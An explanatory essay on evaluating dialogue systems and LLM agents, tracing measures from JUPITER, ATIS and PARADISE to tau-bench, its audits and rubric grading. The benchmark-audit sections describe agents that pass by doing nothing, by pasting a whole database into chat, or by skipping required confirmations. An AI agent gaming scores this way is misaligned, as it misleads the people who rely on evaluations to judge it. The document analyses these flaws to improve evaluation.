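# What Pre-LLM Dialogue System Evaluation Can Teach Agentic Assistant Evaluation

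## From telephone booking systems to LLM agents

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that converses with a person to complete a defined task, such as finding a train or booking a flight. Researchers have built these systems since the 1970s, and from about 1990 they also developed ways to measure how often callers got the right answer, how long that took, and whether callers would want to call again. An LLM agent does a similar job using a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text. The agent converses with a user and acts through tools such as a booking database. A company can give it work that used to need a person, and a mistake may now leave a customer without a flight. How much the older measures can help evaluate agents depends a good deal on how the two kinds of program work.

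### One turn of an older system

In May 1997, a group at MIT put a weather service on a toll-free telephone line, where callers could ask questions such as "Will it rain tomorrow in Boston?" *JUPITER* (Zue, Seneff and colleagues, 2000) describes how the service worked and the more than 30,000 calls it received over two years.

1. A speech recogniser converts the sound into words. It can only choose from a vocabulary of 1,957 words, nearly half of them to do with geography.
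2. A language understanding component parses the words with a hand-built grammar and produces a small record: topic rain, date tomorrow, city Boston.
3. A dialogue manager picks the next action. JUPITER's works down a table of conditions, checking first that the query is complete. If the database lacks what the caller wants for that city, the manager offers other cities nearby.
4. The system translates the record into a database query and retrieves the parts of the forecast that mention rain.
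5. A generator composes a sentence from templates, and a speech synthesiser reads it out.

Booking systems follow the same steps but usually need several turns, because the caller rarely gives everything at once. The pieces of information the system must collect are called slots. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists typical slots for air travel, such as origin city, destination city and departure date, each with a ready-made question such as "Where are you going?" In early commercial systems, the dialogue strategy, or rule for choosing the next action, was to ask questions until all the slots were full, then query the database and report the result. This design goes back to GUS, a travel planner from 1977, and dominated the industry for over 30 years.

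The dialogue manager in such a system receives and sends dialogue acts rather than English. Each act labels what an utterance does and includes any slots it fills. In an example from Thomson's *An introduction to Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2013), "I want a restaurant" becomes inform(type=restaurant). The manager responds with request(food), which the generator turns into a question about what kind of food the user wants. Jurafsky and Martin describe a restaurant system that had only eleven types of act for the user and system combined.

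Much could go wrong at step 1. The standard measure is word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substituted, inserted or left out, divided by the number the person spoke. If "Boston" comes out as "Austin", one word in six is wrong, or about 17%, but so is one slot in three, and the caller gets the weather for the wrong city. On a test set of 2,507 utterances, JUPITER's word error rate was 20.4% overall, 10.4% on clean utterances that stayed within the vocabulary, and 57.3% on the rest. Over a decade later, *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) still put the usual range at 15% to 30% in places like cars and public spaces. This is why so much of the older literature deals with confirmation questions and repairs.

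### Wizard-of-Oz tests

Designers used Wizard-of-Oz tests, in which a person secretly plays part of the system, to learn how people would talk to a system before they built it. *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications* describes how Kelley developed a calendar program this way at IBM in the early 1980s. At first the experimenter sat out of sight and recoded users' typed requests by hand. Kelley then used those requests to build the language processor.

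The best-documented early case is probably the pilot for ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, a shared test task funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *The ATIS Spoken Language Systems Pilot Corpus*, by Hemphill, Godfrey and Doddington, describes the set-up at Texas Instruments. The subject sat in one room with a microphone and a screen and worked through a scenario, such as planning a family reunion for relatives from three cities. In another room, one wizard typed out what the subject said, leaving out the stumbles, while a second wrote the database query. The answer reached the screen about 22 seconds later. The wizards also had to act like a limited machine. According to Price, in *Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, they could retrieve data or send one of a few stock replies, including one saying that the query needed reasoning beyond the system's capabilities.

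Subjects did not learn whether a human was involved until the session was over. When an exit questionnaire asked them to guess, 22 answered no, 8 yes and 7 maybe, and 5 had no opinion. Some of those who suspected a human had noticed that the system handled garbled speech surprisingly well. This limits the method, because people may well talk differently to a machine that gets one word in five wrong. Still, the pilot yielded 1,041 natural utterances, and Hemphill and colleagues judged 740 of them fit for automatic scoring. Each utterance came with a reference answer, a set of rows from the flight database, so any later system could be scored on the same questions.

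### One run of τ-bench

The best-known test of LLM agents in customer service turns the trick around, so that a program plays the customer. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built it at Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents. The name is short for Tool-Agent-User. A run, meaning one complete attempt at a scenario with all its messages and tool calls, has four ingredients:

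- a private instruction, which only the simulated user (in the original, the model GPT-4) can see
- the company rules, which only the agent can see
- the tools, which only the agent can use; the airline version has 13, of which six change records
- a database, here with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, which the agent can reach only through the tools and the simulated user cannot reach at all

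In the paper's opening example, the instruction tells the simulated user to play Mia Li, a concise customer who wants to change her latest reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If that is impossible, she wants the agent to cancel and rebook. The rules give the current time as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. They forbid changes to basic economy tickets. They also forbid cancelling these tickets more than 24 hours after booking, unless the airline has cancelled the flight or travel insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

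The simulated user asks for a flight change. The agent looks up the reservation and finds a basic economy ticket booked 21 hours earlier, at 6 p.m. the previous day. The ticket type rules out a change, but the booking is recent enough to cancel. The agent explains this, offers to cancel and book a new flight, and asks whether to go ahead. The simulated user tells it to cancel, and the agent calls the cancellation tool, which alters the database. The agent still has to make the new booking. When the simulated user has no more requests, it sends a stop signal, and a scoring program compares the database with the key, the correct outcome that the benchmark's builders recorded in advance.

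The agent had to work out those 21 hours for itself. The tools enforce some rules, so paying with a card that isn't in the customer's profile produces an error. But they don't check the 24-hour limit or the ban on changing basic economy tickets, and the agent's rules include an explicit warning about this. If Mia Li had called four hours later, past the limit, the cancellation tool would still have worked.

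### What changed for measurement

The designers of an older system had listed everything it could say or do. A patient tester could read its templates, table of conditions and possible queries, and know the worst it could do. When JUPITER's callers asked for lottery numbers or restaurants, the MIT group added words to the vocabulary and wrote a specific apology. An LLM agent, by contrast, can write any sentence, and some sentences do damage even without a tool call. Yao and colleagues describe agents quoting a wrong price, which may lead the user to cancel or exchange something.

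The agent can also change records. ATIS and JUPITER only read from their databases, so the worst outcome was wrong information. The MIT group behind JUPITER had connected a spoken system to an airline reservation service in 1994, but the designers' code determined when that system could act. In τ-bench, many of the conditions exist only as prose that the agent has to read and apply. Yao and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing the rules from the agent's instructions. The success rate of GPT-4o, their strongest model, fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on a set of shop tasks, where common sense mostly leads to the same actions as the rules. A good score on the shop tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent follows rules.

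A third difference is that a flow chart always gives the same response to the same input, whereas language models pick their words partly at random. Two runs of the same scenario can therefore take different routes and end differently, so a single success is weaker evidence of reliability than it was for the older systems. This is the reason for pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k runs of the same scenario. On the other hand, typed conversation doesn't need a speech recogniser, which was the main source of error in the older systems.

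### Result, path and experience

An evaluation can assess the result of a run, the path the system took to get there, or the user's experience. This distinction predates LLMs. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) discussed two train timetable systems that both misrecognised the city of Torino. One system confirmed every item with a yes-or-no question, and the other included its confirmations in the next question. In the example dialogues, both callers got the same 8 p.m. train to Milano, one after 23 utterances and the other after 10. Walker and colleagues wanted to describe the task in a way that counted those two results as identical, so that they could assess the difference in path separately.

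With an agent that can change records, the three come apart more sharply. Here are four invented variations on Mia Li's call:

| What happens | Result | Path | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cancels without asking, then books the right flight | Good | Bad: the rules require an explicit yes first | Good: she wanted this anyway |
| The agent proposes a flight on the wrong day and she agrees without checking | Bad | Good: it asked before acting and broke no rule | Good, until she gets to the airport |
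| The agent moves the basic economy ticket directly to a San Francisco flight | Bad: the rules do not allow this booking | Bad | Good: quick and painless |
| The ticket is 25 hours old and uninsured, and the agent refuses to cancel it | Good: the record should stay as it is | Good | Bad |

"Result" here, as in τ-bench, means the outcome that the scenario calls for under the company's rules. A customer may reasonably judge the third row differently, since Mia Li gets exactly the flight she asked for.

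A check of the final database catches the second and third cases but misses the first. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn full marks after processing a return the customer never confirmed. A satisfaction questionnaire does worse on this set, since it would approve the three runs in which something went wrong and mark down the only run without a fault. The user's experience still matters. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may answer every question correctly and still fail because its replies are confusing or inconsistent. A database check would miss that too. *τ-bench* doesn't measure experience, so *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) added a survey after each conversation.

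### A short timeline

- **1990.** In June, research groups run the first common evaluation on ATIS. Scoring software compares each system's answer with a reference answer. As Price admits, the procedure ignores all dialogue beyond one query and one reply.
- **1997.** Walker and colleagues publish PARADISE, which uses satisfaction ratings to estimate how much task success and dialogue cost each matter to users.
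- **2000s.** Researchers begin to train dialogue strategies by trial and error and to track the system's uncertainty about what the user wants. Young and colleagues review the results in 2013.
- **2024.** Sierra releases τ-bench in June. GPT-4o, the best model in the paper, succeeds on about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks.
- **2025.** τ²-bench follows on 11 June, by the date that Sierra (2026) gives. It adds a telecom domain where, as *MUA-RL* (2025) explains, the user has tools too, so the agent must sometimes talk a customer through a repair.
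- **2026.** In March Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* corrects many of the original tasks and adds a banking domain with 698 internal documents to search. The best model succeeds on about 25% of the banking tasks at release and, according to Barres (2026), on 37.4% by May. The release also brings back spoken calls, and with them the old recognition errors: one misheard letter in a confirmation code can sink the whole run. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* puts the best voice agent at 30% in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, against about 85% for the best models working in text. In October a Japanese version appears, *J-tau* (2026), whose authors warn that even after revision τ-bench contains some tasks with no solution, or with no single correct outcome.

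## Task success: checking the result against a known answer

Task success is how fully a run achieves the outcome its scenario requires. An automatic check compares the run with an answer key, and most of the difficulty is in deciding what to put in the key.

Task success differs from two older measures that look similar. Concept accuracy is the share of the information in the user's utterances that the system understood. Reference-answer scoring, used in the first ATIS evaluations, gives the share of the system's replies that match a listed reply. For example, the caller who wanted a train from Torino to Milano was asked, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" The system had understood one of the two cities, so concept accuracy for that utterance was 50%. The system's question would count as wrong against a reference answer listing the trains to Milano, because it names no trains. But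 the caller corrected the city and got the 8 p.m. train, so the task succeeded completely.

Walker and colleagues argued that an evaluation of whole dialogues loses little by leaving out concept accuracy. If a system understands callers poorly, either repairs make the calls longer or the results are wrong, and other measures capture both problems.

### Why reference answers failed

Reference keys allowed some variation by including a minimum and a maximum answer. A reply had to contain everything in the minimum and nothing outside the maximum. A system could therefore add departure times to a list of flights without losing marks, as long as the maximum answer included them.

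Evaluators could not use the keys to compare systems that ran the conversation differently. In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*, Walker, Litman and colleagues explain that the method needs one canonical reply to every user utterance. But one system might answer a query with a list of database entries and another with a summary, and either may serve the caller well. Similarly, one system might confirm a city before searching while another searches straight away. The score depended on the dialogue strategy the key's author had in mind, so it couldn't show which strategy was better. The problem would be much worse with LLM agents, since they can ask, explain or look something up at any point.

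### The attribute value matrix

The solution in PARADISE was to ignore the individual replies and score only the information that had changed hands by the end of the call. Walker and colleagues list this information in an attribute value matrix, which is a table of the things the two sides must tell each other and the values each can take. Their example is a toy timetable with four cities and only rush-hour trains:

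| Attribute | Possible values | Who needs to learn it | Key for the Torino scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System | Torino |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System | Milano |
| Departure range | morning, evening | System | evening |
| Departure time | 6 a.m., 8 a.m., 6 p.m., 8 p.m. | Caller | 8 p.m. |

After each call, the evaluator fills in the values the caller and system arrived at and compares them with the last column. The long and short Torino calls from the previous section produce identical tables, so they count as equally successful.

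Walker and colleagues thought the matrix would work for more than timetables. For a system that helps someone repair an electronic circuit, they included attributes for the type of fault and for whether the repair had worked. For a train service that also takes bookings, they added a "request type" with the values "reserve" and "purchase". This attribute records only what the caller asked for, so a system could understand "reserve" perfectly and then reserve the wrong seat, a gap that matters for LLM agents.

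### Correcting for chance

Suppose that 85% of calls end with the right departure range and 78% with the right departure city. The first figure looks better. But a system that guessed would get the range right half the time, because there are only two options, and the city right only about a quarter of the time. Walker and colleagues corrected for this with κ (kappa), a statistic that researchers already used to measure how far human annotators agree:

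κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of values on which the calls and the keys agree, and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. κ is 0 for a system that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. In the example above, κ is .70 for both attributes.

To show the whole calculation, Walker and colleagues made up results for 100 calls to each of two systems, loosely based on real ones. System A confirms items as in the longer Torino call, and system B as in the shorter one. The results go into a confusion matrix, which has a column for each value in the keys and a row for each value that came out of the calls. Agreements are counted on the diagonal, and misunderstandings that nobody corrected are counted off it. Each call has four attributes, so each system has 400 entries. In 25 scenarios the departure city was Torino, and system A got the departure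 city right in 16 of them.

1. **Agreement.** System A's diagonal adds up to 318, so P(A) = 318/400 = .795. System B's adds up to 236, so P(A) = .59.
2. **Chance.** Each column total, divided by 400, gives that value's share of the keys. Squaring the 14 shares and adding them up gives P(E) = .079. This is how often a guess would be right if the guesser picked values in the same proportions as the keys. It is the same for both systems because they faced the same scenarios.
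3. **Result.** For system A, κ = (.795 − .079) / (1 − .079) = .777. For system B, κ = .555.

Walker and colleagues warn in a footnote that putting all the attributes into one matrix inflates κ. The pooled calculation counts "evening" and "8 p.m." as possible guesses for the departure city, so it underestimates chance agreement, P(E). For departure city alone, P(E) is .265, compared with .079 for the pooled matrix. One alternative they suggest is to calculate κ for each attribute and take the average. On their figures, this gives about .70 for system A and .41 for system B, so both scores fall and the gap between them widens.

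κ also counts values rather than calls. System A's 82 wrong values could be spread over 82 different calls, or they could pile up in as few as 23. Somewhere between 18 and 77 of its 100 callers got everything right, and κ is .777 in either case. Anyone who wants to know how many people were actually served needs the plain success rate per call as well.

### The same idea in τ-bench

τ-bench applies the principle to records instead of information. In one of the scenarios from Yao and colleagues, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever option saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

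The key for this scenario contains one change to the database, the return of the bottle with a refund to her credit card, and two pieces of text, "54.04" and "41.64". The scoring rule is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the key's changes would produce, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required text. Otherwise they are 0, so a run passes only if both parts are right. The agent can look up whatever it likes and phrase its messages however it likes.

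This closes the gap in the train-booking example, because the scoring program checks the reservation itself. It also catches mistakes that an attribute value matrix would miss. The matrix lists only what the task requires, so a system could book a second seat by accident and keep a perfect κ. τ-bench compares the entire database, so any stray change that remains at the end fails the run.

This method requires every scenario to have exactly one correct outcome. If an instruction doesn't say how the customer wants to pay, the simulated user may choose a different card each time, and the check will fail runs in which the agent acted correctly. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each draft, read the transcript and tightened the instruction, repeating this until they saw no ambiguity left. They then ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked all those with few or no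 successes. This is a sensible way to find answer keys that are too strict, but it tends to miss keys that are too lenient, because those tasks have high success rates and so aren't checked.

### An agent that does nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks. They checked whether each task requires the ability it is supposed to test, and whether a passing score means that the agent completed the task. Seven benchmarks had problems with the first and seven had problems with the second.

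In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks (19 of 50), the user asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. It scores 38% on the airline tasks, higher than GPT-4o's 35%, but only 6% on the shop tasks.

The text check has a similar weakness. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, the required text comes word for word from the database, so an agent can pass by pasting the whole database into the chat. In a real shop, that would be a serious data breach. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues also warn about negation, which this kind of matching ignores. An agent that told Mei Davis she would *not* save 54.04 would still have produced the required string.

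Zhu and colleagues say these faults overestimate performance by 38% and 40%. Those figures are right for the trivial agents, but GPT-4o's score wasn't necessarily inflated by nearly as much. Some of its passes were presumably real refusals, in which it looked up the ticket, read the rule and explained the problem, but we can't tell how many from the total score. It would help to score the tasks that require a change separately from those that don't, because an agent that does nothing would get zero on the first group.

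A better fix is to check for something the agent must do when it refuses a request. τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, splits the criteria into separate categories. A task can specify the state of the database, what the agent must tell the user, which actions it must take, and further conditions in plain English. A key could then require the agent to look up the reservation and tell the customer that the ticket can't be changed, so an agent that said nothing would fail.

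### When the key is wrong

A more basic problem is that many of the original keys were wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every τ-bench task by hand. In one shop task, the key required exchanging an item for an identical one, although the rules require a different option. In an airline task, the key required giving a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The rules allow this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the rules would fail the task.

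They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions left out details that affected the outcome, for example by telling the customer to pay with "the credit card" when the profile contained two. By their estimate, the faults had limited scores to roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. They then corrected the keys, filled in the instructions and ran three models on both versions, averaging over three runs:

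| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |

The corrections also moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first on the airline tasks. With only 50 tasks, some of this may be noise, but a jump of more than 33 points is hard to explain by noise alone. Cuadron and colleagues both corrected the keys and clarified the instructions, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

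Others reached similar conclusions about the airline tasks. A Princeton leaderboard page, *Benchmark*, lists 24 of the 50 as having known faults, and the leaderboard offers a cleaned version with the other 26. Many of Sierra's corrections in τ³-bench came from Amazon's audit, and several came from Anthropic. The maintainers fixed 27 airline tasks and 26 shop tasks, according to *τ-bench*, an article on the reference site Systems Analysis that summarises their notes. Some fixes closed loopholes that let an agent reach the right database state by an unintended procedure. When the maintainers reran several models, airline scores rose by about 14 to 20 points, while changes in shop scores ranged from a slight fall to a rise of about 5.5 points.

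This makes it risky to compare scores across versions. Sierra reports that the best models now routinely pass 80% of the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Agents have clearly improved a lot since GPT-4o was tested on the airline tasks in 2024, but part of the rise in scores comes from the repairs to the test.

Builders of new tasks still make these mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds 580 tasks in the style of τ-bench, with emotional customers. Its creators replayed every key to confirm that the listed actions would run. They also reviewed every task by hand and found that 101, about one in six, needed correcting. The manual review was necessary because replaying a key can show that its actions are possible, but not that they are right. The creators also had a person play the agent on selected tasks that every model had failed in every run. The person completed them, which is good evidence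 that those keys were reachable.

Even a correct answer key can go out of date. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a computer, includes tasks on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its web browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points. τ-bench avoids this problem because its database is a fixed copy and the date in its scenarios never changes.

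### Two right answers, half a job and a lucky result

A task can have more than one right result. In one airline task, the customer books a flight and is entitled to free bags. The original answer key had no bags on the booking. Cuadron and colleagues decided that three free bags would be just as good, and rewrote the key to accept either. The PARADISE follow-up proposed the same remedy decades earlier, allowing an attribute to have several right values joined by "or". This works when there are few alternatives and someone thinks of all of them, but each free choice multiplies the number of right results. A booking with four acceptable bag totals and three acceptable flights already has twelve. Evaluators could instead ignore the fields that don't matter, but then they would miss anything unwanted an agent did there.

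Listing the alternatives also treats them as equally good. Walker and colleagues acknowledged that κ gives no extra credit for offering an express train instead of a local one, and suggested either a version of κ that allows for degrees of difference or a task-specific success measure. τ-bench mostly avoids the issue by writing the preference into the scenario, so that only the cheapest option is correct, although real customers often have less definite preferences.

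κ gives partial credit. For a single call in the train example, three right values out of four give a κ of about .73, two give .46 and one gives .19. All attributes count equally, so a call that gets the caller a train from the wrong city still scores about .73. τ-bench would give that call zero. Yao and colleagues classed 19% of 36 failed GPT-4o runs on the shop tasks as partly resolved requests. In one of their examples, the user wanted the address corrected on all orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

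For agents that change records, all-or-nothing scoring seems the better default. Mia Li, the airline customer from the previous section, wanted her ticket cancelled and a new one booked. If the agent cancels and then stops, it has completed half the task and left her worse off than if she had never called. But all-or-nothing scoring gives this run the same zero as one in which the agent does nothing, so the kinds of failure are worth reporting as well as their number.

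An agent can reach the right result by luck. The correction in κ applies to an average over many calls, so κ can't be used to identify which calls were lucky. In τ-bench, random changes to a large database will almost never produce the correct one, so guessing is less of a concern, except in tasks where the right answer is to change nothing. But an agent can also comply with a rule by luck. Suppose it cancels Mia Li's ticket without checking when she booked it. She booked 21 hours earlier, inside the 24-hour limit, so the database ends up correct and the run passes. If the ticket had been 25 hours old, the same agent would have broken the rules. One remedy is to test pairs of scenarios that differ only in the fact that matters, here the booking time, and to give credit only if the agent gets both right.

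### What carries over to LLM agents

Evaluators can still separate what a run achieves from how it gets there, almost exactly as they did in 1997. This is probably more useful now because an LLM agent can reach the same result by so many routes. They can also still list several correct values, within limits.

The chance correction does not carry over, at least not as a formula. It needs a finite list of possible values, and no such list exists for the final states of a database. For attributes with unlimited values, Walker and colleagues proposed using the values that turned up in the data. This goes wrong with the 50 original airline tasks. If each final database counts as a value, the 19 tasks where nothing should change share one value. Assuming each of the other 31 has its own, P(E) = (19/50)² + 31 × (1/50)², or about .157. An agent that does nothing has a P(A) of .38, so its κ is (.38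 − .157) / (1 − .157), or about .26, when it should be zero.

The reason is that κ corrects for a guesser who picks values in the same proportions as the keys, whereas this agent picks the most common value every time. The difference is small in the train example, where a system that always named the most common departure city would be right 30% of the time, against a P(E) of 26.5% for that attribute. It is larger in τ-bench, where the corresponding figures are 38% and 16%.

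Zhu and colleagues recommend a simpler method: run a trivial agent and publish its score next to the others. That score can also replace P(E) in the formula, which shows a wider gap between GPT-4o's two results than the raw percentages do. Its 35.2% on the original airline tasks becomes about −.05, slightly worse than doing nothing, and its 61.2% on the shop tasks becomes about .59.

All of this assumes that the evaluator set the task. In their follow-up paper, Walker and colleagues noted that task success is objective only when the user's task is well defined, as in a controlled experiment. When people call for their own reasons, deciding whether they got what they wanted usually takes a subjective judgement. A company that deploys an LLM agent has the same problem with every real customer. It can see exactly what the agent changed in the database, but it has no known answer to compare the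 changes with.

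## Judging answers and tasks that have no key

Suppose a customer called Ana asks a travel company's agent for a few days by the sea in August with her father and two children. The trip can't be too expensive, and her father can't walk far. With 20 seaside towns, ten hotels in each and 15 possible starting dates, there are 3,000 possible trips before anyone picks an outing. Many of them would suit her, so grading against a key that contained only one would fail nearly every good plan.

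Nobody can list all the tasks in advance either. A company can test its agent on a few hundred invented scenarios, but real customers will keep asking for things the test left out, such as help getting a cello to Porto for a funeral. Ana may not know what she wants until she sees some options, so her goal can change halfway through.

### Comparing a reply with a human's reply

In the 2010s, researchers who built chat systems often used a recorded human reply as the answer key. If a human travel agent had answered a message like Ana's with "How old are the children?", they would give a program the same message and measure how closely its reply resembled the recorded one.

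The usual measure was BLEU, which came from machine translation. It counts how many of the words in the new reply also occur in the recorded one, then does the same for runs of two words, three words and so on. BLEU-2 stops at pairs and BLEU-4 at runs of four. The score is the geometric mean of these shares, with a penalty if the new reply is shorter than the recorded one. Here are two possible replies to Ana, ignoring punctuation:

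| New reply | Words shared | Pairs shared | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What ages are your kids? | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| How old are the hotels? | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | √(0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.77 |

The first reply is as good as the human's and scores nothing. The second is useless to Ana and scores well.

In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) tested whether such cases average out. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a technical support forum for the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: one picked at random, three from dialogue programs and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers rated every reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers dropped two volunteers who barely agreed with the rest.

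On Twitter, BLEU-2 had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. On Ubuntu it was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Liu and colleagues split the raters randomly into two halves, the halves correlated at about 0.95, so people could tell good replies from bad ones even though BLEU mostly could not. Measures that compared the meanings of words did no better than BLEU. The Twitter correlation also depended partly on punctuation and common words such as "the", and it fell to 0.20 when these were removed.

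Liu and colleagues only tested free conversation. They thought BLEU might do better on narrow jobs, such as turning the dialogue act request(food) into a question. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) later compared two components that do this job inside otherwise identical booking systems, and BLEU ranked them in the wrong order. The component that composed its own sentences scored 51.6 out of 100, and the one that reused sentences from a collection of human conversations scored 33.1. But the system with the lower BLEU score completed 80.9% of its tasks with a simulated user, against 43.0% for the other. Part of that gap may come from the simulated user, which had learned to understand language from the same collection.

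### Inform, Success and the recorded history

That collection was MultiWOZ, about 10,000 written conversations in which one person played a visitor to Cambridge and another played the information service. It came with two measures that judge what the system found for the user. Nekvinda and Dušek (2021), in *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, give the definitions:

- **Inform rate:** the share of conversations in which the last hotel, train or other item the system offered meets all the user's constraints, in every domain the user asked about.
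- **Success rate:** the share in which the system also gave every detail the user wanted, such as a phone number.

This made it easier to judge tasks with many right answers. If Ana wants a cheap hotel with parking, any such hotel is correct, and nobody has to list them all.

The scoring was less careful than the definitions. Systems wrote placeholders instead of names and numbers, so the scoring program could check that a reply contained a phone number but not whether it was the right one. To work out which hotel the system had offered, the program searched the database using the system's current record of what the user wanted. If several hotels matched, it picked one at random. Some research groups instead accepted any overlap between the search results and the right hotels. Nekvinda and Dušek rescored 13 systems with a single program and concluded that the published figures were not comparable.

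A deeper problem with the measures was that the conversation never depended on the system under test. At each turn, the system received the recorded conversation between the two people up to that point and produced one reply. The next turn continued from the recorded human's reply instead. Suppose a system asks Ana about her budget where the recorded human asked about the children's ages. Ana's next message is still "six and nine", and the system never gets the budget. If the system confuses August with April, the mistake disappears from the conversation because the recorded human got the month right. Testing on a recorded history can therefore underrate a sensible system that does things in a different order and overrate one that makes mistakes early.

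Takanobu and colleagues measured what happened when systems had to live with their own replies:

| System | Success on recorded histories | Live, with a simulated user | Live, with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaRL | 79.2% | 47.7% | 23% |
| DAMD | 60.4% | 48.5% | 23% |
| TSCP | 45.3% | 11.8% | not tested |
| Pipeline with hand-written dialogue strategy | not tested | 80.9% | 62% |

The first three were neural systems of the kind that led the field at the time. On recorded histories, LaRL scored 19 points higher than DAMD, but it also received a correct record of what the user wanted, which it didn't have in live use. In tests with people, the two tied. The pipeline, built much like the older telephone systems, beat both easily. The live tests used different goals and a different scoring rule, so accumulated mistakes can't explain the whole drop. But the transcripts do show mistakes spreading.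 One system missed the user's price range and then got stuck while the simulated user repeatedly asked for a postcode.

BLEU and the MultiWOZ rates are now mostly of historical interest as measures of whole systems. τ-bench and its successors run every conversation live. Recorded histories are still useful for the narrower purpose of seeing where an agent's choices differ from an expert's in the same situation.

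### Comparing actions instead of words

In *The Behavior Gap*, Baidya, Das and Gao (2025) tested three language models at the software company Intuit. They gave each model the first part of a conversation between a customer and a human expert, asked for the next reply, and compared it with the expert's. They compared the dialogue acts in the two replies and the tools used to produce them, rather than the wording. "How old are the children?" and "What ages are your kids?" match because both are requests for information.

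Baidya and colleagues used MultiWOZ, a spoken version of it, and private recordings of customer support calls that averaged 120 turns. The gap between the models and the experts was widest on the support calls, where GPT-4o's F1 score was 0.46 for dialogue acts and 0.14 for tools. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the agent does things the expert didn't or leaves out things the expert did. The models packed more acts into each reply than the experts, used tools more often and copied more text straight from what they had looked up. GPT-4o's ratings on the support calls rose by 22% when it was told which acts the expert had chosen, and by 26% when it was told which tools the expert had used.

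These results are useful for diagnosis, but the numbers are uncertain. GPT-4o also labelled the acts and tools, with an F1 of only about 0.75 on the two labelling tasks used for the support calls, so some of the apparent gap must be labelling error. The experts' tool use was guessed from their words. GPT-4o also graded the replies, including its own. The paper gives the number of support calls as 53 in one place and 832 in another. The study tested no reasoning models, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

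Treating the expert as the standard can also misjudge the agent. If the expert asks Ana a question and the agent offers her three towns to react to, the acts don't match, although the agent's approach may work just as well for someone with vague wishes. Even a less useful question, such as "How old are the hotels?", would match, because it is also a request for information. Comparing single turns can't show which conversation would have ended with a good holiday.

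### How a rubric is made

Evaluators now mostly use rubrics to grade open-ended work. A rubric lists the conditions that a good answer to one particular task must meet. An LLM judge, which is a language model used as a grader, then checks the run against the rubric.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, describe the process in detail. Their benchmark has 77 everyday tasks, including trip planning, and at least three people had to agree on every step:

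1. **List the conditions.** Some come from the request and others from what any sensible person would expect. For example, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice about the cold even if they don't ask for it. The tasks have 7.6 conditions on average.
2. **Decide how to check each one.** Code checks sums, dates and file formats. For facts, a model opens the web page the agent cited and looks for support. Only matters of judgement go to the judge alone.
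3. **Describe the grades.** The writers group the conditions into components, give each a weight, and describe what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5.
4. **Try it out.** They grade good and bad trial answers and revise the rubric until it accepts different good answers and penalises known mistakes.

Part of a rubric for Ana's trip might look like this. The rubric's writer has to turn "nothing too expensive" into a number, say €1,500, which the simulated Ana reveals if the agent asks.

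| Condition | Check |
|---|---|
| The prices add up to the stated total, which is at most €1,500 | Code |
| The hotel has a lift and room for four on those dates | Model reads the hotel's page |
| Every day suits both the children and a man who can't walk far | Judge, from 1 to 5 |

For the last condition, a 5 could mean that every day includes something for the children near a place where her father can sit. A 3 could mean that he would spend one day at the hotel with nothing to do, and a 1 could mean that the plan doesn't account for him at all.

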